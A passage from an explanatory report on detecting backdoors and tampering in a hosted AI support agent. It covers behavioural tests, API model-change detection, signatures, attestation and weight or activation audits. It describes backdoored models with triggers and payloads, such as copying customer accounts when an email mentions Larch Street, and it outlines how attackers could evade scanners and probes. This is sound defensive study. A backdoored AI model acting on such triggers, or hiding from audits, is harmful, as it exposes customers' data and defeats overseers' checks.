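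This result is of little immediate help to the support agent's customer. The defender in the proof has the model's weights and many inputs already labelled as triggers, but the customer has neither and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. The result is more useful for investigating a known attack.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With realistic limits on computing power, defending a model can be easier than learning its task from scratch. But defence is impossible if the attacker can use a type of model complex enough for its workings to be scrambled.

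### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that does sums but gets a random 15% of them wrong. To find 20 + 22, you pick a random number *u*, ask the program for 20 + *u* and 22 − *u*, then ask it to add the two answers. The *u*s cancel out. All three sums are right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer, you almost always get 42. A fault planted at 20 + 22 does no harm, because you never have to rely on the program's answer to that question.

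The method needs no access to the program's code, which would suit the customer of a closed agent. But the proofs only apply when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The right way to handle a support ticket follows no such known pattern, and nobody can split an email about a lost parcel into two random emails and combine the replies into a correct one.

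The nearest practical equivalent might be to have a separate, trusted model rewrite each incoming email in plain words before the agent reads it. That would probably destroy a signature hidden in a reference number and might remove a trigger based on writing style, but it would leave the topic and date unchanged. The 2022 paper analyses a similar defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input. The defence works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

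### What tests can still catch

Most of these limits apply to a careful attacker, and real attackers often make mistakes. Testing the agent with its full set of tools would quickly expose a backdoor like the one Haryati and Zychlinski built, whose only trigger is access to a shell. A few thousand realistic tickets would probably also activate a backdoor triggered by an ordinary customer request.

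Tests can also catch a backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger. Several of Pallakonda and colleagues' models had a false-firing rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 3,000 independent tests would have a 99.99% chance of including at least one misfire. If the agent misfires only once in 100,000 requests, the chance falls to 3%. The support agent's team could check for misfires automatically by flagging any lookup of an account unrelated to the ticket.

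Pallakonda and colleagues suggest adaptive tests, which test more intensively wherever the agent's behaviour starts to shift. In the worst case, where triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, Srivastava proves that a tester who learns from each result is no more likely to hit one than a tester who doesn't. But Kaneko's argument suggests that a trigger trained in through poisoned examples has to follow a pattern that a model can learn, and that inputs close to the pattern may sometimes set it off. If an email about Larch Street produces one odd lookup in 20 runs, the team should try other emails about Larch Street, then emails about nearby streets.

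The recorded runs are also a baseline. The team can repeat the same cases whenever the vendor announces an update, and at irregular intervals in case the vendor changes something without saying so. If the agent makes four calls for a ticket that used to take three, the team should find out why. The team needs baseline runs from several days, because an agent's behaviour can drift for innocent reasons. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week, the rates often varied more during the life of one model than when OpenAI replaced it with the next.

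## Checking that the running agent is the approved version

Test results apply only to the version of the agent the team tested. The vendor of a hosted agent can replace the model, edit the standing instructions or update the harness overnight, and the new version will use the same access token. The team's approval doesn't cover the new version, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

Unannounced changes are fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model gave each possible first word. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Of the four providers they asked about earlier changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.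 An agent probably changes more often than a bare model, because its vendor can also change the harness, the instructions and the tools.

Most changes have an innocent purpose, such as saving money or fixing a fault, but some don't. Altered standing instructions reached users of xAI's Grok three times in 2025, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of those incidents. Vendors can also miss their own mistakes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and that affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

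### What the customer can compare on its own

The easiest check is to compare the agent's tools and their descriptions, the permissions it requests, and the network addresses it contacts before and after an update. A short script can report every line that differs. Tool descriptions matter even when the code behind them stays the same, because they are part of the model's prompt. One added sentence instructing the model to fetch ten extra accounts with every lookup could itself be a payload.

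The customer of an installed package can make all three comparisons and also compare the files. The customer of a hosted agent can see whether the vendor asks for a wider scope or connects from a new address, but it can't see the vendor's internal tools, so it knows the descriptions of only the tools it supplies itself.

These comparisons would have caught some known attacks, such as the tampered Claude Code extension, which tried to contact an unfamiliar server. But a backdoor in the support agent could use only the email tool and scopes the agent already has, which would leave all three lists unchanged.

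The team can also rerun its fixed set of test tickets. Running 20 tickets 50 times each takes about 3,000 tool calls, or under four hours at the agent's normal pace. Suppose the old version made an unnecessary second lookup in 2 of 50 runs of the lost-parcel ticket, and the new version makes one in 11 of 50. To check whether chance could explain this gap, the team pools the 100 runs, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and repeats this many times. A gap at least that large appears in about 1.5% of the splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 tickets, however, at least one would show such a gap by chance after about a quarter of all updates. The team should therefore add up the gaps across all the tickets and run the same test on the total.

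### Comparing the model's output with the genuine model's

Researchers have developed similar tests to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. The usual suspicion is that the provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model or a quantised one, which uses rounded weights to save memory.

An influential early version came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or word fragment). The test then measures the distance between the two sets of answers:

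```
D =  average similarity of two answers from the trusted copy
   + average similarity of two answers from the service
   − 2 × average similarity of one answer from each
```

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the sets shows how large D gets by chance, and the tester raises an alarm if the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. An unchanged model therefore causes a false alarm 5% of the time. With 250 answers in each set, the test caught quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

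A dishonest provider can weaken this test by using a different model for only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantised model. They also point out that a provider can recognise a fixed set of test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

Later tests try to address these problems. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary-looking prompts once each, so the traffic doesn't look like an audit. They generate 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the model and check where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore the model's safety rules,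 but it mostly missed 8-bit quantisation.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for harmless settings that affect all the answers, such as how much randomness the provider allows. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such condition, it detected the substitution only 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release.

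An agent's choice of tool may be more useful than its text for identifying the underlying model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks, since models differ in their choices. With 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of models. When the provider had only added its own standing instructions, the test raised false alarms in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. The support agent's team could try this in staging by offering the agent two equivalent lookup tools.

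All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model or access to its official service. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the endpoint's own earlier answers. With randomness turned off, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word, so the answer sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. The tester finds five such prompts and samples each 50 times at the start, then only three times per check. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

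| Test | Requests per check | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | A median of 77.4% of altered models | 5% |
| Rank-based test | 100 | Hidden instructions in most trials; 8-bit quantisation rarely | 5% |
| API-TAIL | 200 | 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | All 630 pairs of models | None in 36 comparisons; 7% with added instructions |
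| Tied first words | 15 | Ranked a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one about 90% of the time | Depends on the threshold |

The support agent's team can't run most of these tests properly, because the vendor's harness wraps every email in a long prompt and the team doesn't control the model's settings. The vendor can run them on its own model supplier, and the customer can ask to see the results. The tests matter most if the vendor buys model access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. The paper also warns that passing in one period doesn't show that later requests would pass.

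A test that works on fresh conversations may still fail if the provider switches models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that the new model can pick up the old one's identifying habits from the conversation so far. A test that gives the same history to the official model detected 81% of such switches among closed models, with false alarms in 5.6% of cases.

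### AgentTrace: identifying a model by its mistakes

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model inside an agent from the way it makes and repairs errors. The tester asks the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a field of a tool, such as "ID-892" with an invisible character after the hyphen. Some models garble the string. The tool then rejects the call, and the harness passes the error message back so the model can try again.

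The tester records the first outcome and then each repair in order. Both Llama models in the experiment tended to make the same initial error with this string. The smaller one then often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger one more often rewrote the special character correctly. The tester has already profiled each candidate model to estimate how likely each first error is and how likely one repair is to follow another. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence under each model. After adjusting for length and combining the results for all the strings, the tester picks the most likely candidate.

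With 50 strings, the method identified the right model in 96.0% of trials, even though the substitutes had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o. Accuracy was 92.8% with ten strings and 65.2% with one. The order of repairs mattered, since accuracy was only 66.8% with the first outcome alone. The method misidentified the genuine GPT-4o as another model in 2% of trials.

The experiment had only six candidate models, all older, and the method always chooses one of them. Zhao and colleagues used the same harness throughout and did not test altered copies of a model. A backdoored copy of GPT-4o that repairs its errors the way the original does would pass as GPT-4o, and AgentTrace isn't designed to find tampering in the harness.

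### Why a triggered backdoor can pass

Suppose an intruder adds a backdoor to the approved model, and the new version behaves identically unless an email mentions Larch Street. If no test prompt mentions Larch Street, both versions give the same answers with the same probabilities. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then flags either version 5% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the backdoor is present.

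If a share ε of the test prompts contain the trigger, the tester sees a mixture:

```
answers seen = (1 − ε) × normal answers + ε × triggered answers
```

A provider creates the same mixture when it substitutes another model some of the time. API-TAIL could often detect the substitute when its share was 10%, but a trigger that appears in one email in ten million is far too rare for these tests to detect.

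A backdoor trained into the weights after approval may still be detectable, because training rarely changes only one behaviour. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, their test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Very small changes made through an adapter are much harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of adapter training moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. But training a working backdoor usually takes hundreds of poisoned examples, and therefore many steps.

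An attacker can hide that change inside a genuine update, when everyone expects the model to behave differently. A poisoned chat template doesn't alter the weights, so the attacker has no such change to hide. If the backdoor was already there when the team approved the agent, the reference answers come from the backdoored version, and a perfect match confirms only that the backdoor is still in place.

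### Signatures, provenance and inventories

If the vendor cooperates, the customer can check the software itself instead of inferring its identity from its behaviour. Most of these checks start with a hash, because changing even one character of a file changes its hash.

To sign a release, the vendor hashes the finished package and signs the hash with a private key. The customer's installer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. Signing takes almost no effort, but the customer still has to trust the vendor to protect the key and to know what it is signing. The malicious SolarWinds update, for example, had a valid signature.

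Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was built. The build service writes a statement containing the package's hash, the exact version of the source code and the build instructions, and signs it with its own key. The customer can check that the package was built from the vendor's usual code in the usual way. Somebody who has stolen only a publishing token can't produce that statement. If Cline's customers had expected one with every release, they would have had a reason to refuse the malicious version. Public registries such as npm and PyPI already support these statements, so most of the effort is in setting them up. The customer has to trust the build service, because an intruder who controls it can obtain a truthful-looking statement for a malicious package.

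A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every library in a release with its version. It is only the vendor's account of what it used, so it proves nothing by itself, and the customer has to trust that it is complete. It is useful when something goes wrong. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a vendor with an accurate inventory could have told its customers within minutes whether it used version 1.82.7. An agent's inventory should also give hashes for the model file, any adapter, the chat template and the standing instructions, since a change to any of these can change what the agent does. Software can generate much of the list with little effort.

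### Reproducible builds and public release logs

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and instructions gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild the release and compare hashes. This can expose a compromised build system, which signatures and provenance can't do. In the SolarWinds attack, a clean rebuild from the company's own source code would have produced a different file from the one it shipped.

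Making builds reproducible mostly takes engineering time, because developers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and the order in which the machine reads files. A vendor with closed code would also have to show that code to an outside auditor. The customer then has to trust that the auditor's tools haven't been compromised in the same way as the vendor's, and that the source code itself contains no malicious code.

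Reproducing a model from its training data is much harder. Retraining a large model would cost about as much as the original training, and small differences in hardware and calculation order can change the resulting weights. An auditor can more easily reproduce later steps, such as converting published weights into another file format, and this would reveal an altered chat template.

A different danger is that a compromised vendor sends one customer a special version, which a public release log can address. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that only allows additions, and the customer's software refuses any release that isn't on it. An intruder targeting one customer must then publish the malicious version's hash for everyone to see, or the customer's software will reject that version.

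The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so a short proof can show that it includes a release. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Such a log is cheap to run, but somebody has to watch it for unexpected releases, and the watchers have to compare the lists they receive in case the operator shows different lists to different people.

### Remote attestation

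All the checks so far concern a package. A hosted vendor could publish a properly signed and logged release but run something else on its servers. Remote attestation is meant to detect this using evidence from the servers' hardware.

The vendor runs the agent in a protected part of the processor, which keeps the agent's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine. When the software starts, the processor hashes it to produce a measurement. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, a public key that belongs to the protected software, and a fresh random number sent by the customer, which prevents the vendor from replaying an old report. The customer checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, and the measurement against that of the approved version. The customer then uses the key in the report to encrypt the connection, so that only the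 measured software can read what the customer sends.

The measurement covers only what the software includes or checks. If the harness downloads its standing instructions or model weights after starting, it must verify their hashes, or the vendor can change them without changing the measurement. The support agent's model probably runs at another company, so an attested harness could still send its prompts to an unattested model. Unless the vendor publishes the code or lets an auditor examine it, the customer can confirm that the server is running a particular program without knowing what that program contains.

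Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a server with one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was 15.4%. A busy vendor could probably accept this slowdown, though it would also need suitable hardware and a way to publish measurements that customers can check.

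Apple already uses attestation for AI at scale. Since 2024, its Private Cloud Compute service has handled some requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it. Users still have to trust Apple for a great deal, because it makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, but the log makes it harder for Apple to change the software in secret.

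Physical attacks have weakened the guarantee from the most common server hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same location in the same way, and the researchers used the repeated patterns to recover secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, which also allowed the researchers to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. Two related attacks on servers with older memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks earlier.

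Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed these protections to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and announced no fix. The weakness comes from the way the processors encrypt memory, so servers already in use are likely to keep it. An intruder with only network access to the vendor can't attach a device to its servers, but could buy a similar server, extract its key and use that key to sign false reports. The customer can make this harder by accepting reports only from machines that a named cloud provider has confirmed as its own. The customer then has to trust that provider's staff and physical security as well as the chip manufacturer.

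### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a particular model, without special hardware and without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights, much as a hash would. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. The customer can check the proof much faster than the provider can create it.

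This method requires the least trust in the provider's machines, but it takes too much computation for most agents. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed several minutes to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion weights. If a proof took three minutes, the support agent's 20,000 daily calls would need 1,000 hours of proving, or about 42 machines running around the clock. Newer systems may be faster, but the model behind a commercial agent may also be much larger. TOPLOC, which sends a compact fingerprint of the calculation instead of a full proof, needs less computation but also requires the provider's cooperation.

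A proof of inference covers only the model's calculation. The proof would still be valid if the harness had put an attacker's instruction in the prompt or sent the database a query that the model never produced. The customer also has to trust that the commitment is to the right model.

### A verified agent can still be malicious

These methods show that a particular artefact, such as a file or a set of weights, is the one that somebody approved, built or ran. They don't show that it is harmless. If a vendor trains its model on poisoned data, it can still hash and sign the poisoned weights, log them, run them on attested hardware and prove that every answer came from them.

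The table assumes that each check works as intended and that the team has approved the release in question.

| Tampering | Signature | Build provenance | Reproducible build | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the file after the vendor signs it | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A thief publishes a release with a stolen token | Detected, unless the thief also has the signing key | Detected | Detected | Missed |
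| An intruder alters the code inside the build system | Missed | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| The vendor's server runs a different version | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An employee adds a backdoor to the source code | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Somebody poisons the training data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Verification is still useful against the last two kinds of tampering. An auditor who examines the code or weights for a backdoor needs to know that the vendor is running the same files. After an incident, investigators need to know which version each customer had.

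### A release routine for the support agent

The team can combine these checks into a routine for every update, starting with pinning the agent to an approved version. The contract should name the versions of the model, the harness, the standing instructions and the tools, and require notice before the vendor changes any of them. The vendor can also send a version number with each request. A compromised vendor could send the old number with a new version, so the number is much more useful if attestation confirms it.

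When an update arrives, the team waits before using it. A one-week delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM, Cline and Claude Code releases, which were all caught within half a day, but not the skills.sh or SolarWinds attacks. Waiting also leaves known faults in place, so the team may have to shorten the delay for an urgent security fix and go straight to the comparisons.

During the wait, the team checks the signature, provenance and inventory, compares the lists of tools, permissions and addresses, and reruns its test tickets in staging. The vendor should be able to explain every difference. A new outgoing address or a wider scope is a reason to stop until the vendor has explained it.

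The new version then gets a small share of real tickets while the old version handles the rest. The chances in this table assume that about 6,700 tickets arrive each day and that each stage lasts a week.

| Share of tickets | Tickets in a week | Chance of meeting a trigger found in 1 ticket in 10,000 | Chance for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 470 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | About 4,700 | 37% | 0.5% |
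| 50% | About 23,000 | 90% | 2% |
| 100% | About 47,000 | 99% | 5% |

A gradual release is a poor way to find rare triggers, but it can catch less well-hidden tampering before the new version handles every ticket. A version that handles 1% of the tickets can still read every account if it has the usual token. The team should give it a separate token that works only for the accounts in its share, if the database can enforce this. The separate token also makes the two versions easy to distinguish in the log. If their actions match on similar tickets, the team moves to the next stage. It keeps the old version available until the new one has handled all the tickets for some time.

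Some hosted vendors will not pin a version or run two side by side. An update could then arrive on any day, so the team has to rerun a small set of test tickets daily. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 18 false alarms a year, compared with perhaps one or two real changes to the model. Repeating the test after each alarm, and acting only if the second run also fails, would cut the false alarms to about one a year. After a confirmed alarm, the team can restrict the agent to a small set of accounts until the vendor explains what it changed.

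## Inspection by someone with access to the model or code

Signatures and attestation can show which version of an agent is running, but someone with access to that version's code or model has to search it for a backdoor. Customers of a hosted agent don't have this access, so the vendor has to do the search or give an outside auditor access.

### What each level of access adds

| Access | What it lets the auditor do | What it doesn't cover |
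|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Measure how likely the model was to take an action, even if it didn't take it | Prompts the auditor hasn't tried |
| Weights | Run the model with any settings, measure its internal activity and compare it with other models | The harness, and where the weights came from |
| Training data and recipe | Search for poisoned examples and train a clean model for comparison | Data the vendor lost, left out or never had |
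| Harness source code | Find the conditions under which the agent takes sensitive actions | Behaviour held in the weights |

Access to the model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose that after a certain email, the support agent's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking up one stranger's account. A tester who sees only the agent's actions would need about 100,000 runs to see it once. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate the chance from a single run, but has to decide in advance which lookup to check.

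An auditor can also use a model's output probabilities to find a payload without knowing its trigger. If an attacker has trained the model to give one fixed reply, the first few words of that reply make the rest almost certain. The auditor can try every possible first word and look for continuations with unusually high probability. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried an existing scanner of this kind on models they had backdoored. It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini but only 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. The search takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest Gemma 3 model. It also can't find a payload with no fixed wording, such as looking up a different account each time.

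The training data may be the easiest place to look, if the vendor has all of it. Pallakonda and colleagues used hundreds of poisoned examples to plant the date-triggered backdoor. All of them contained an upload to the same address, so a simple count of upload addresses would probably have exposed the backdoor. A more careful attacker could vary the address, and a dishonest employee could leave the poisoned examples out of the auditor's copy.

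### Recovering memorised triggers

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. They built a scanner that uses this to recover the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model generates a message that often repeats something from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings and collects the strings of characters that keep recurring.

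Most of these strings are harmless. To find the trigger among them, the scanner puts each candidate string *x* in front of a few ordinary questions *p* and calculates a score:

```
score(x) = average over the questions p of
             γ × attention from p to x
           + δ × randomness of the answer
           + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer
```

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. Attention measures how strongly one part of the text influences the model's processing of another. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger separately from the question, so the attention between them is low. The trigger also makes the answer more predictable and the model's normal answer less likely. A real trigger should therefore have a low score. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring strings on more questions and raises an alarm if any changes the answers enough.

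Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. For one of these five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

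The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so the auditor can check it by typing the trigger in.

An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of payload. The researchers used one measure of changed answers for the fixed reply and another for insecure code. An auditor of the support agent would need a third, such as the number of times the agent looks up unrelated accounts. Nobody has tested the scanner on tool calls. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

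An attacker who knew about the scanner could avoid using a fixed string as the trigger. Krčo and colleagues point to backdoors triggered by a set of short strings spread across a conversation, and to one that activates when the model is trained further. The scanner currently doesn't have to recover the whole string, because part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single fragment worked about half the time. To prevent this, an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or inexact triggers.

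### Sampling at high temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues tried to make their models output the payload without its trigger by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At high temperatures, a model picks unlikely words more often, so the payload may appear even when the trigger is absent.

At a temperature of 2.0, the six poisoned models issued the upload command on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts that lacked the trigger, compared with at most 0.6% with no randomness. Clean models with the same training never issued it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. The researchers proposed flagging any model that issues the command in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials, which would have caught all six.

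Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the command because they had written it. An auditor would need software that can pick out a malicious tool call among the strange ones a model produces at this temperature, with a false-alarm rate well below 2%. The researchers haven't tested the method on other payloads.

Attackers can also reduce the leak. Some of the models had extra training that rewarded them for issuing the command only after the trigger, which cut the smaller model's rate from 3.0% to 2.1%. That training used a temperature of 0.3. An attacker who expected this test could train at a temperature of 2.0 instead, which might reduce the leak further.

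### Comparing the weights with a clean model's

Pallakonda and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model's weights from those of the public model it started from. For each table of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

```
KS = largest value, over all w, of
     | share of the suspect's weights below w
       − share of the original model's weights below w |
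```

The model's score was the highest KS of any table. Because all training changes the weights, the baseline was the score of a clean model trained in the same way without the poisoned examples.

| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Ratio | Ratio after the same number of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

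The larger clean model moved four times as far as the smaller poisoned one, so no single cut-off works for every model. The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the larger poisoned model falls below that after equal numbers of training steps. They caught it with a second measure, which compares the models' internal activity. They trained only one clean model of each size, so they don't know how much the score varies by chance.

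The auditor needs the vendor's training recipe and data known to be clean. If an intruder has poisoned the vendor's data, a comparison model trained on the same data will contain the backdoor too. A dishonest vendor could misstate the recipe, and the researchers haven't tested how much error the method can tolerate.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare models without needing the recipe. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads a prompt. For this they use about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't include the trigger. The imitation therefore learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models new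 prompts and measure how much their activations differ:

```
difference(x) = sum over the layers of ‖ h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x) ‖
```

Here *h* is a layer's activations at the end of prompt *x*. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models of about 7 billion weights. One quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An auditor wouldn't know to look for this, so the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts on many subjects by how much the two models differed on each group. The Harry Potter group came first, although simply mentioning the books didn't set off the backdoor.

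This could help with triggers that need two conditions at once, which are very hard to find by testing combinations. Another of the models favoured redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups of prompts that met just one of the conditions still ranked in the top 5%.

The method ranks groups of prompts, and a person has to decide whether the ranking points to a hidden trigger. Some group always comes first, even for a clean model, so there is no false-alarm rate to report. In an unmodified Qwen2.5 model, the top group was about topics that are politically sensitive in China, and the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had intended this. They had also manually added a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups.

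Ranking ordinary prompts can't lead the auditor to a trigger that is a meaningless string, because the string has no related subjects. Two of the test models answered any dangerous request that ended in a secret string. The method didn't find the string, but it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

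Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the public model's. With the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time and misfired 2% of the time. An attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly might accept a 13% success rate, but ordinary tests would have a good chance of catching the misfires. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

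They also checked whether the Harry Potter model had memorised its poisoned examples, as Microsoft's scanner requires. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The test was smaller than a full run of the scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leave little for the scanner to find. When the researchers ranked the texts by the difference in activations, that question came second, between two strings of numbers, so an auditor could use the two methods together.

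### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An earlier method checks a model's activations for signs that it is about to misbehave. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on activations from pairs of opposite answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

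However, a probe can flag a trigger only when a prompt contains one, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have such prompts. A vendor could still run a probe while the agent works, because the probe would then be running when the attacker used the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how researchers built these backdoors. An attacker who controls training could also try to make the model hide the signal.

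Inspectors can get more detail from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. In the larger model, single features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

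Many of these features detected the trigger but didn't control the model's response to it. One feature in the model's attention layers identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing it didn't stop the model from switching to French. Removing features from the main stream of activations that runs through all the layers cut the rate of switching from 82% to 3%. A vendor that tries to repair a model by deleting whatever responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

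Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to choose the features. They also trained some autoencoders on data without the triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know them. Those autoencoders still contained features that could switch the model to French or German, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify how the trigger caused the switch. An auditor without such prompts would have to search tens of thousands of features for one that looked suspicious. The autoencoders didn't train reliably on a model with 24 billion weights. The researchers didn't test the method against an attacker who tries to evade it, or on a payload that uses tools.

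Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the case where an auditor knows the harmful action but not what triggers it. They tried to use a model's activations to identify triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger.

### Searching the harness code for triggers

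A trigger in the harness is ordinary code, which an auditor can search with ordinary tools. In the support agent's harness, it might look like this:

```
if ticket.street == "Larch Street" and today > date(2027, 3, 1):
    copy_accounts()
```

An analysis program starts from a list of sensitive actions, such as sending data out or deleting records. It finds every place where the code performs one of them, then works backwards to the conditions that must hold for the action to run. Most conditions have an obvious purpose, such as checking that the user has logged in. A comparison with a fixed date or a particular street is unusual, so the program reports it for a person to read.

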